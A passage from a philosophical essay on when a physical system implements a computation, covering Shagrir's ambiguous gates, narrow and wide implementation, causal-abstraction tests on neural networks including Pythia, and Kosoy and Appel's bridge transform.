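| 2 | 0 | 5, 8 | 01 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 8, 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 8, 8 | 11 | 11 |

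With the higher threshold, this is the counter's usual run. With the lower one, the device follows the rules L′ = L OR x and H′ = H OR L OR x. It goes to 11 at the first 1 and stays there, so its state shows whether a 1 has ever arrived. Each reading passes the recombination test, since the gates produce the correct outputs for every combination of voltages.

Implementation is narrow if a system's inner workings alone determine what it implements. It is wide if the answer also depends on how the system is connected to sensors, actuators (parts such as motors that turn signals into movement) and its surroundings. This device implements both machines on a narrow view, but may implement only one on a wide view.

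### Choosing one reading

We could look at the part that uses the output. A lamp that needs 7 volts will show 1, 1, 0, 1 during this run, which fits the counter. A lamp that needs only 4 volts will show 1, 1, 1, 1, which fits the other machine.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini proposes one such choice, in which what a system computes depends partly on how it interacts with nearby parts, such as a keyboard and a display, or an animal's sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Shagrir objects that the nearby parts can be ambiguous too. Suppose the AND/OR gate drives an arm that moves when the output is high and otherwise seems to stay still, which favours AND. If we then look more closely and find that a middle output moves the arm a little, we have to decide whether that counts as movement.

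Harbecke and Shagrir (2019) argue that nearby mechanisms don't determine which computation a system performs, so we have to look at the wider environment. The environment might determine the computation if, for example, only a large movement reaches an apple. But a medium movement might reach a small apple, and then we have to ask again which computation the system performs.

Shagrir's own solution is representational content, meaning what the states stand for. If a low voltage stands for apples and the other two stand for oranges, the gate computes OR. This result depends only on which voltages share a content. In Shagrir's hardest case, middle and high both stand for oranges, but the arm moves only for high. Shagrir says OR explains how the device sorts fruit, although AND may explain when the arm moves. Both explanations seem correct, so the example gives little reason to think the device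 computes only one of the two functions.

Shagrir also holds that a device can implement both machines whatever its states represent, and that content matters only when we classify what it is computing. Rescorla goes further in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), arguing that implementation itself sometimes requires semantic properties that no causal organisation supplies. Rescorla has in mind cases like the machines that run Euclid's algorithm in base 10 and base 13.

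Frances Egan, who thinks that computation does not depend on content, discusses a similar arm in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. In one scenario, the arm moves if either of two sensors is stimulated, and in the other it moves only if both are. The system between the sensors and the arm has the same causal organisation in both scenarios, so the difference must lie outside it. It could be an ordinary causal difference, such as how strong a signal the arm needs. Ma and Kanai likewise think a computation can depend on causal relations to the environment and still be objective, as long as it does not depend on what an interpreter stipulates.

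We could also describe the gate by its three-level table instead of choosing between the two-level readings. The philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo each defend a version of this. Shagrir replies that an ordinary two-level AND gate would then never compute the same thing as the three-level gate, even if engineers used the two interchangeably. We don't need to choose here, because anyone who knows the three-level table can derive both two-level readings from it.

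### Running both at once

*Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the narrow view, on which neither a system's environment nor its role in a larger system affects its computational structure. The paper acknowledges that most philosophers who write on the question now take the wide view. It also grants that surroundings can affect what our thoughts are about. Living among water may be part of why a thought is about water, but it doesn't follow that living among water changes the computation behind the thought.

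The narrow answer suits someone searching a world for one algorithm. If they are looking for a counter, they will find one in the three-level device, and it doesn't matter that the device also runs something else. The additional computation is a bigger problem for people who think that running the right computation is enough for a mind.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, raise what they call the many-minds problem. If a brain runs several computations at once and each is enough for a mind, it should have several minds, but each of us seems to have only one. They argue that the environment cannot select the right computation, because it interacts with the brain in several ways at once. A lamp that lights at 7 volts might also become slightly warm at 5, so its light would fit one computation and its warmth another.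 If we added a device to detect the light, we would have to ask which of the device's own properties matter, and so on without end.

One way to stop the regress is to identify each kind of mental state with a particular kind of physical state in the brain. Those physical states then determine which computation we perceive a laptop as running. This works, but it gives up the idea that raised the problem, since a mind is no longer a matter of computation and could not exist in a different material. It also doesn't explain what a system computes in a world without observers.

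The regress is a problem only for someone who needs physics to pick out a single computation. When we ask whether a world runs the counter, we have already picked the computation.

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir suggests that one system with two minds could be built from gates with three levels. The two might even be copies of the same mind in different states, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. The building block is a gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. If high is read as 1 and low as 0, this gate computes AND whether middle is read as 0 or as 1. When both inputs are middle, it computes 0 AND 0 on the first reading and 1 AND 1 on the second.

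Chalmers accepts that one physical system could have two minds, and compares this to a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this makes the computational view less plausible, partly because the extra mind would be deluded about its situation.

The construction is limited, though, because computers also need inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose the input to an inverter is at the middle voltage. If only high counts as 1, the input is 0, so the output has to be high. If middle also counts as 1, the input is 1, so the output has to be low. No gate can output both, so the two copies could never have different inputs at an inverter. Two fully independent copies would need at least four levels on each wire, so that it could carry a separate 0 or 1 for each copy. That would be much like Chalmers's computer with two programs, which is not especially puzzling.

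### Moving the boundary inward

Chalmers holds that a system needs a capacity for input to be a mind, since otherwise a videotape of a person's life might qualify. People who are blind, deaf and paralysed seem to be counterexamples. Chalmers describes their brains as combinatorial-state automata, and also suggests moving the system's boundary inward. We can count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input, instead of light reaching the eye, and treat outputs similarly. The person's brain may receive no such stimulation, but if it did, its state would change in the right way.

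Like gluing the feeder, cutting the wire between the feeder and the counter leaves all eight transitions in place, because the counter would still respond correctly to 2 or 8 volts at the cut end. Moving the boundary inward won't help if the damage is inside the gates.

If we draw the boundary further in, we also get a different algorithm. If a person's eyes don't work, their brain may still run everything from the optic nerve onwards, but it doesn't run an algorithm that starts with light and includes the processing in the retina. We have to decide which of these algorithms we are looking for, as we did with the level of detail.

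### Moving the boundary outward

Sometimes part of the algorithm is outside the body. *Wide Computationalism* (Wilson, 1994) gives the example of multiplying with pen and paper. To work out 47 × 36, most people write down 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1,410, and add the two to get 1,692. If someone secretly changes 282 to 283, the answer will be 1,693. The figure on the paper is a stored value that later steps read, just like the counter's cells, so someone looking only inside the person's head would not find the whole procedure.

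Wilson argued against the view that a computational psychology must describe people without mentioning their environments. Egan had reasoned that two people who are exact physical duplicates must be running the same computations. Wilson replied that this assumes the computing system is the person. If the system also includes the paper, a duplicate of the person alone need not duplicate the system. Gabriel Segal accepted that larger systems were possible but thought that a whole person was the largest integrated computing system we actually find. This is an empirical question, and Wilson cites research on vision that treats patterns of light and dark in a scene as the formal input to a computation in the viewer. Kersten, Dewhurst and Deane later applied Wilson's idea to theories on which thinking depends on the body and its environment, in *Resolving Two Tensions in 4E Cognition Using Wide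 Computationalism*.

Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) separates Wilson's claim, which is about where the parts of a computation are, from the claim that a system's surroundings help determine which computation it performs. We could accept that the paper is part of the multiplying system and still hold that the inner workings of the person and the paper together determine what they compute. Implementation would then still be narrow, but the system would have a larger boundary.

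### What chooses the next operation?

*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, July 2026) proposes a criterion that bears on where to draw the boundary. An experiment motivated the criterion. In it, a droplet bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, and the slope of the waves where the droplet lands pushes it sideways. The waves therefore store a record of where the droplet has been, and the droplet reads a little of it at every bounce. When the experimenters shifted the timing of the bounces by half a wave cycle, the droplet retraced its path for a while and made new waves that cancelled the old ones.

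The droplet resembles a Turing machine because it writes, stores, reads and erases information. But Dehghani does not count it as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters decided when to shift the timing. Dehghani's closure criterion requires that some internal state of the system be read out and determine the next operation. The droplet and its bath could meet the criterion if we added a detector that triggered the shift whenever the waves became strong enough.

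The criterion explains why a computation on slips of paper seems to need a person. The slips hold H and L, but nothing in them selects which rule to apply next. If we draw the boundary around the person and the slips together, the selection happens inside it. The counter is a less clear case. If we treat "add 1" and "leave alone" as two operations, the feeder selects between them, so the counter alone fails the criterion and the counter with its feeder passes. A complete world has nothing outside it, so it can't fail because something outside selected its operations.

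The criterion does not define implementation. A pocket calculator multiplies even though a person presses its keys, and Dehghani allows for computation that someone controls from outside. The criterion is also easy to meet, since a device that merely switches between two operations at every step meets it.

Dehghani requires physical states that stand for different symbols to be separated by more than twice the uncertainty in the system's state. This requirement doesn't settle whether Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR. The gate has a one-volt gap at each threshold, so both readings meet the requirement as long as the uncertainty is less than half a volt.

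### One program with four connections

Suppose a program steers a robot around obstacles. At each step it receives one camera picture, called a frame, and writes a command for the motors. We can run the program in four ways. In the first, it is connected to a real camera and motors. In the second, it receives recorded frames and its commands go nowhere. In the third, it is connected to a simulated room, where its commands move a simulated robot. In the fourth, it is disconnected and receives no frames.

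| Connection | Narrow view, boundary at the program's memory | Wide view, algorithm includes steering a robot | View based on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and motors | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Recording | Runs | Does not run | Runs if the frames still stand for obstacles |
| Simulation | Runs | Runs only if a simulated robot counts | Runs if simulated obstacles can take the place of real ones |
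| Disconnected | Runs if it would respond to a frame | Does not run | Depends on whether its states still stand for anything |

On the narrow view, Chalmers's treatment of the person without working senses also applies to the disconnected program. The program must still be running, because a copy on a disk that no computer has loaded wouldn't respond to a frame.

The answers in the last column depend on what gives states their content, and Shagrir does not tie the view to a single theory of this. But content matters to Shagrir only through which states share it, so replacing real obstacles with simulated ones need not change the computation. If the disconnected program's states had no content, Shagrir would say there was no fact about which of the implemented machines it was computing. Someone who follows Rescorla and makes real obstacles part of the algorithm's definition would not count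 the simulation as running that algorithm.

These views lead to different answers when the program is a reasoner trying to locate itself. On the narrow view, an observation is a frame arriving in memory, whatever its source, and an action is writing a command. So the reasoner has to consider worlds in which its frames come from a recording or its commands do nothing.

The program can sometimes distinguish a world that responds to it from a recording. Suppose it turns left or right at random ten times, and each time the next frame shows the turn it chose. An unrelated recording of left and right turns would match all ten choices only about once in 1,024 tries. But if the recording comes from an earlier run of the same program, with the same starting state and the same random numbers, the program will make the same choices and the frames will always match, so nothing it can calculate will distinguish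 the two runs.

On a wide view that requires a working camera and motors, the observation is light reaching the camera and the action is a movement of the robot. The reasoner would then be certain that its frames were live, because it would not exist in any world where they came from a recording. If someone did play it a recording, it would have ruled out the world it was actually in. Our counter would have the same problem, because its feeder delivers a stored list of symbols whatever the lamp shows.

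This is a strong reason for a reasoner to use the narrow view when it looks for itself, even if a wide description better explains what a robot is for. It also suggests where to put the boundary. The reasoner's inputs are the variables that its source code reads but the rest of the program never sets. Other variables hold its commands. If the code relies on a notebook or file to store intermediate results, that belongs inside the boundary, as in Wilson's paper.

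A reasoner that uses content to locate itself must also work out what the program's states stand for in each candidate world, using only the law and the starting state. Shagrir accepts that a fully naturalistic theory of the mind that relies on computation would also have to explain content without assuming it. Until someone has such an explanation, a reasoner can't apply this test to a world described only by its physics.

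## Test the match by intervening: results from neural networks

Almost every test so far depends on what a system would do if one of its parts were in a different state. Researchers can check very little of this in a brain, because they can record and control only some of its neurons at a time. An artificial neural network runs on an ordinary computer, so they can read every number in it, change any of them and let the network continue. Several groups have used this access to test whether a trained network runs a particular algorithm.

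### Intervene, then translate

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats implementation as a relation between two causal models in Pearl's sense. An intervention on such a model fixes one variable while the others still follow their rules. We run a model by starting with the variables that depend on nothing else, then working forwards to those that depend on them. The counter fits this format if we treat each cell at each step as a separate variable.

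Let L be a detailed model of a system and H a simpler model of an algorithm. (In this section the letters stand for "low-level" and "high-level", not for the counter's cells.) We need a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler model and run that. Both must give the same answer. Every state of H has to correspond to some state of L, but L may have states that correspond to no state of H. Putnam's mapping for the rock satisfies the equation only when we don't intervene.

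A constructive abstraction is a stricter kind of exact transformation. It assigns each variable of H its own separate group of variables in L, whose values together determine the value of that variable. Some variables of L may belong to no group. This is very close to Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), in which each component has its own region.

The usual way to check a match is an interchange intervention. We run the system on one input and record the value of some part, then run it on a second input and set that part to the recorded value. This is the recombination test from the discussion of CSAs, restricted to values that some input produces.

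### The same-or-different circuit

The standard example comes from a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. An animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if both pairs match, such as two identical squares and two identical faces, or if neither does, such as a square with a circle and a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not learned it.

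A circuit can solve the task with three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares the first pair and outputs B₁. The second compares the second pair and outputs B₂. The third compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also describes a small neural network that implements this circuit. The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which we can take to be 0 or 1. Each of its units adds up weighted inputs and then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The first layer has two units for each pair:

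p₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), p₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

q₁ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), q₂ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, p₁ and p₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. So p₁ + p₂ measures how different the first pair is, and q₁ + q₂ does the same for the second pair. Writing p and q for these sums, the second layer has four units:

r₁ = ReLU(p − q), r₂ = ReLU(q − p), r₃ = p, r₄ = q

The output is Y = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 0.99r₃ − 0.99r₄).

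To compare the network with the circuit, we let B₁ = 1 when p₁ = p₂, B₂ = 1 when q₁ = q₂, and C = 1 when Y = 0. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

In the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. To set B₁ to 0, as if the first pair didn't match, we run the network on an input whose first pair is 1, 0, find that p₁ and p₂ are 1 and 0, and copy these two values into the run on the original input.

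| | Circuit (B₁, B₂, C) | p₁, p₂ | q₁, q₂ | r₁ to r₄ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| With B₁ set to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the ordinary run, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which stands for C = 0. After the intervention, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so Y is 0, which stands for C = 1. Both answers match the circuit's. The minus signs are essential because weights of +0.99 would make Y 1.98 when neither pair matches, which would stand for the wrong answer.

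The network has only 16 possible inputs, so we can check every interchange intervention on B₁ by pairing each input with all 16. All 256 interventions give the right result. But the match fails if we set both p₁ and p₂ to 1. They are equal, so B₁ should be 1, and if the second pair matches, C should be 1 too. Instead, Y comes to 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which stands for 0. No input makes both p₁ and p₂ positive, and the definition lets us leave this combination without a meaning. So even in a network designed to implement the circuit, the result depends on which alternatives we count.

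### Choosing different variables

Sometimes a system has the right structure only if we divide it into variables differently. Suppose a second circuit has one wire, D₁, that indicates whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No wire indicates whether the second pair matches, but we can define B₂ as D₁ XNOR D₂. For instance, if D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, the second pair can't match. The pairs (D₁, D₂) and (B₁, B₂) contain the same information, and a change of variables that loses no information is called a translation.

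A simple intervention on the new variables may be a complicated operation on the old ones. To set B₁ to 0 in the second circuit, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and replace the gate behind D₂ with one that computes whether the second pair differs. We can still change B₁ and B₂ in either order and get the same result.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a system if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that system. It proposes that a system implements an algorithm when this relation holds for a translation in a permitted class. The second circuit implements the first if we permit every translation, but not if we permit none.

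Translations matter for trained networks because training tends to spread information over many units. Suppose we care about two variables, a and b, and two units hold a + b and b − a. If a is 1 and b is 0, the units hold 1 and −1. To change b to 1 without changing a, we have to set the units to 2 and 0. Setting only the first unit to 2 would make a 1.5 and b 0.5, values that the rest of the network may not be able to use. Apart from a change of scale, the translation from the units to a and b is a rotation by 45 degrees.

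Some researchers had argued that neural networks could not generalise properly on tasks like Premack's. Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained networks that did, and looked for the same-or-different circuit inside one. They could not find it by assigning groups of units to B₁ and B₂, but they found it when they rotated the space of a layer's activity.

Distributed alignment search assigns each variable of the algorithm a number of directions in a layer. It then uses gradient descent to rotate these directions until swapping the values along them between two runs makes the network give the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in a fresh set for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

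### If every translation is allowed

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that it only multiplies the old variables by constants and adds them up. Nothing in the definition of abstraction-under-translation requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any translation that handles each layer separately and loses no information, every network that meets five conditions implements every algorithm with the same behaviour. The theorem covers all interventions that set variables to values that could arise from some input, or from an earlier intervention of this kind. The conditions are:

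- Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as they could with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activity leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
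- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the networks behind most language models) with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activity.

The proof recodes each layer using new variables. A real number has infinitely many digits, so each new variable can encode the layer's entire activity. The whole input can then be recovered from any one of them, so we can calculate on paper what value a variable of the algorithm should have and let the new variable stand for that value. This makes the match hold on ordinary runs.

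An interchange intervention creates combinations of values that no ordinary run produces, such as one variable's value from one text with another variable's value from a different text. The recoding has not yet assigned any pattern of activity to these combinations, so we can give each one an unused pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that suitable patterns exist, and there are always enough of them because small changes to a pattern leave the output the same.

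Two of Chalmers's constructions, the input memory and the copying device, also rely on complete records. The copying device had to grow exponentially to hold them. A network layer avoids this growth only because the proof assumes numbers with unlimited digits. On a real chip, a number may have 32 bits, too few to describe a whole layer, so the proof applies exactly only to an idealised network.

The parity keeper, which failed the CSA test, shows the effect on a small scale. We now allow a translation that uses its working cell and its tape together. We count the 1s on the tape, add one if the cell doesn't match the parity of that count, and take the result modulo 4 to get the values of the counter's two cells. Whatever combination we start from, both values then change exactly as the counter's rules require, so the keeper implements the two-cell counter under this translation.

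The interventions are odd, though. Suppose the tape has a single 1 and the cell holds 1, which stands for 01. To change only the low value to 0, we have to flip the cell and erase the 1 from the tape. Flipping only the cell takes the keeper to 10, which changes both values.

The lookup table passes in the same way, except near its edge, because setting one of the values amounts to moving the device to another place in the table. The film and the stone still fail, since no choice of inner variables makes them respond to the feeder. A keeper without its tape also fails, because it loses information about the input. Unrestricted translation therefore makes the right behaviour and a complete record of the inputs enough to pass again, but it doesn't make every system compute everything.

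### Learning the maps

The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but it may be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of translation map: one that only assigned groups of units, a linear one, and a non-linear one built from a separate neural network that can run backwards as well as forwards.

The first experiment used Premack's task and a network with three layers of 16 units that was more than 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, the match with the same-or-different circuit became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer holds B₁ and B₂ there as separate values. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also gave a match of over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually became good enough.

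In another experiment, the researchers knew what each network had learned. The task was to judge whether (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆). One algorithm evaluates the two bracketed conditions and combines them with OR. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then combines the results with AND. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to hold the inner variables of the OR algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the AND algorithm. They then tested both networks for both algorithms.

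| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR algorithm | OR algorithm | Perfect | Almost perfect |
| OR algorithm | AND algorithm | About 75% | Almost perfect |
| AND algorithm | AND algorithm | Perfect | Perfect |
| AND algorithm | OR algorithm | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm each time, but the non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is better evidence than the results on Premack's task, where nobody knew beforehand which algorithm the network was using.

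The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete a text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the text named the giver first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and aligned it perfectly with models that had random weights. The 410-million model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when training was complete.

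These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. The map itself probably learned the task, so the computation is in the mapping, as it was with the copying device. An untrained model's activity still contains the text in a scrambled form. The map learned from a million examples to unscramble it and to write back activity that made the remaining layers produce the right name.

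Some of the maps could not be learned. One algorithm for Premack's task copies the first object into an inner variable and does everything else in one step. No map scored much above 50 per cent for this algorithm, which is about chance. The largest non-linear map reached no more than 55 per cent even on its 1,280,000 training examples. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the map fitted more than 99 per cent of them, presumably by memorising them. The information about the first object was still present in the network, but the map was too small to extract it in general.

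The results for Pythia also changed when the researchers tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data. On these names, no map worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The researchers also checked five other versions of this model. One version learned the task but no map aligned with it, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

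*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* concludes from these experiments that the maps are strikingly hard to find. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but a fairly small non-linear map was enough for most of the others. The practical problem therefore remains, even though real chips do not satisfy the theorem exactly.

### Several algorithms in one network

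Even if we restricted translations, more than one algorithm might still match a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations of each one. A typical network learned XOR with two hidden layers of three units. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways, neither of which used a translation that mixed units together.

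One search removed units and connections in every possible way and kept the 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting each remaining unit as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per network, or about 45,500 in all. The other search started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for the formulas' inner variables and pass every interchange intervention. It found 159 ways to do this, including at least one for each formula.

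As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match in the search that began with formulas, and none had exactly one interpretation in the search that began with sub-networks. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

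Part of the reason is that we can interpret one unit in several ways, depending on the threshold we choose, as with Shagrir's gate with three voltages. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so we have few chances to rule out a false interpretation. Networks with more units give us more places to look for a match.

Méloux and colleagues call many of these explanations incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the same network or put the same algorithm in different places. This is not a problem for someone asking whether a system runs a given algorithm, since a system can run several at once. But an engineer who finds a perfect match for one algorithm has not shown that the network works only that way. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve this, because simplicity never singled out one explanation in these experiments, and being one unit larger is a weak reason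 to reject a rival.

### Which translations should we allow?

Chalmers requires each component to have its own region, which excludes any translation that mixes regions. Trained networks often don't meet this requirement, even when a rotation reveals a clear match. But if any translation is allowed, an untrained network can match almost as well as a trained one. We need a rule in between, and researchers have suggested several.

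Linear maps are the most common choice. A linear map can't do much calculation. Also, if a rotation can separate a variable, the next layer can probably read it easily, because layers start by multiplying and adding. Researchers have found linear variables in language models for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. The experiment with the OR and AND algorithms also supports the rule.

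But some networks store information in other ways. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. In some of them, the direction of an activity pattern encoded the symbol and its size encoded the symbol's position. Researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss the algorithm in such a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this kind in a large pretrained language model, although it cites work from 2026 on other complex arrangements that models naturally produce. Linear maps can also mislead, since Sutter and colleagues found that such maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

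The linear rule also does not carry over easily to other systems. In a neural network, the units provide the numbers to add and multiply. A row of people with hats has no such numbers, and the counter can be described by its voltages, charge or temperature. We would have to choose the physical variables before we could say which maps were linear.

We could instead allow any map but prefer simple ones, and be suspicious of a map that needs about as much calculation as the algorithm. The parity keeper's map is suspicious by this standard because it has to count the 1s on the tape modulo 4, which is the counter's whole job. The wired counter's map only compares two voltages with a threshold.

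This is hard to turn into an exact rule, because we would need to know how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activity. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the probe's description, but never settled the question. A strict limit on the map's complexity would also exclude some genuine cases. If a computer stores its data in compressed form, the map has to decompress it, which may take more work than the program itself, but the computer is still running the program.

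Another suggestion is to require a map to work on inputs not used to find it. In the experiment with new names, this test separated the trained model from the untrained one when the ordinary scores did not. The requirement also helps with prediction. If a network has a general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two others, we can expect the procedure to work for Turkish lira as well as dollars. Jing Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on changed versions of a task.

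Still, this requirement would not exclude the parity keeper, because counting the 1s modulo 4 works for every tape. The untrained language model failed because its map had learned something particular to the names, and a better map might avoid this. Someone who knows the law of a candidate world can also work out the result for every input before choosing a map, so they have no untested inputs in the relevant sense. For them, asking whether a map generalises is mostly another way of asking whether it is simple.

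*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the liberal result but separates the question of implementation from what makes a good explanation. Even a complicated translation tells us exactly how to control a system and what would happen if we did. If we only want to know about one fixed device and one fixed set of inputs, it is hard to say what more a causal account should provide. We usually want more because we have seen only some of the inputs, or because we expect the system to keep learning. A good explanation then has to use variables close to how the system works, and the right choice may differ between brains and artificial networks.

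This suits researchers who study neural networks, because they can judge a proposed algorithm by its predictions. It is less helpful for someone who must decide whether a candidate world contains a two-cell counter. If they accept every translation, they have to count the parity keeper as one, along with any suitable network that has learned the same outputs, whatever its method. To exclude these, they have to choose a limit on translations, because the law and the starting state don't supply one.

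## Let a reasoner look for itself in its own world model

Every test so far needs a mapping from physical states to an algorithm's states, and therefore a limit on which mappings to accept. Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, needs no such mapping. It varies the result of a program instead of the state of a physical part, and checks whether the world would then have to be different.

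Suppose someone types 7 × 9 into a calculator and the display shows 63. If 7 × 9 had been 64, the display would have shown 64, so the result makes a difference to that world. A world in which no display, brain or pile of stones would have been different does not compute 7 × 9. Strictly, 7 × 9 could not have been 64, but a reasoner that hasn't yet done the calculation has to allow for several answers, and the theory builds on this kind of ignorance.

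### Mathematics and physics in one hypothesis

A computational universe assigns an output to every program. For three programs that each output 0 or 1, there are eight computational universes, only one of which is correct. Computational universes assign outputs even to programs that never stop. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that this causes no problems, because a reasoner will never get evidence about the output of such a program.

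A physical universe is a complete history of the world. Each hypothesis can describe it in its own terms, such as quantum fields or tennis balls.

In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a list of allowed pairings of a computational universe with a physical one. Suppose a reasoner is about to run a program r and read the result off a screen. Its hypothesis might allow "r outputs 0 and the screen shows 0" and "r outputs 1 and the screen shows 1", but neither mismatched pairing.

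More generally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over such pairings. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when someone doesn't know which probabilities are right. An infra-Bayesian reasoner judges each policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which that result is best.

### One program and one screen

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform finds the computations that a physical universe realizes. A computation is realized if the reasoner's hypothesis would rule out that universe had the computation's result been different. The transform pairs each physical universe with sets α of computational universes that are all compatible with it. A computation r is realized according to α if every member of α gives r the same output, and is not realized if some members give 0 and others 1.

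The table shows three hypotheses about r, in each case supposing that r in fact outputs 0.

| Hypothesis | Allowed pairings (r, screen) | Possible sets α | Is r realized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows r's output | (0, 0), (1, 1) | {0} | Yes |
| The screen is blank either way | (0, blank), (1, blank) | {0}, {0, 1} | It need not be |
| The screen is blank and r is certainly 0 | (0, blank) | {0} | Yes |

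In the first case, a screen showing 0 is incompatible with r = 1. In the second, the blank screen is compatible with both results, so r need not be running. The transform also allows the smaller set {0}, so r may still be running somewhere that the hypothesis doesn't describe.

In the third case nothing in the world depends on r, yet r counts as realized. The blank screen can't occur together with r = 1, because the hypothesis rules out r = 1. The transform can't distinguish a result that the physical world fixes from one the reasoner is simply certain of.

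### The exact definition

Let Γ be a finite set of computational universes and Φ a finite set of physical ones. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on pairs (γ, φ), with γ in Γ and φ in Φ. Θ must include all mixtures and limits of its members, and every contribution smaller than a member. At least one member must have a total of 1.

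The bridge transform of Θ is the set of all contributions θ on triples (γ, α, φ), where α is a subset of Γ, that meet two conditions:

- θ(γ, α, φ) is positive only if γ is in α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ is in Θ, where θₛ(γ′, φ) is the sum of θ(γ, α, φ) over all γ and α such that s(γ) = γ′ and γ′ is in α.

The first condition requires the correct computational universe to be among the compatible ones. For the second, we move the probability from each γ to s(γ), discard whatever lands outside its α, and then drop α. The hypothesis must allow what remains. If α contains only results that the physical universe leaves open, we should be able to swap one for another and stay within what the hypothesis allows.

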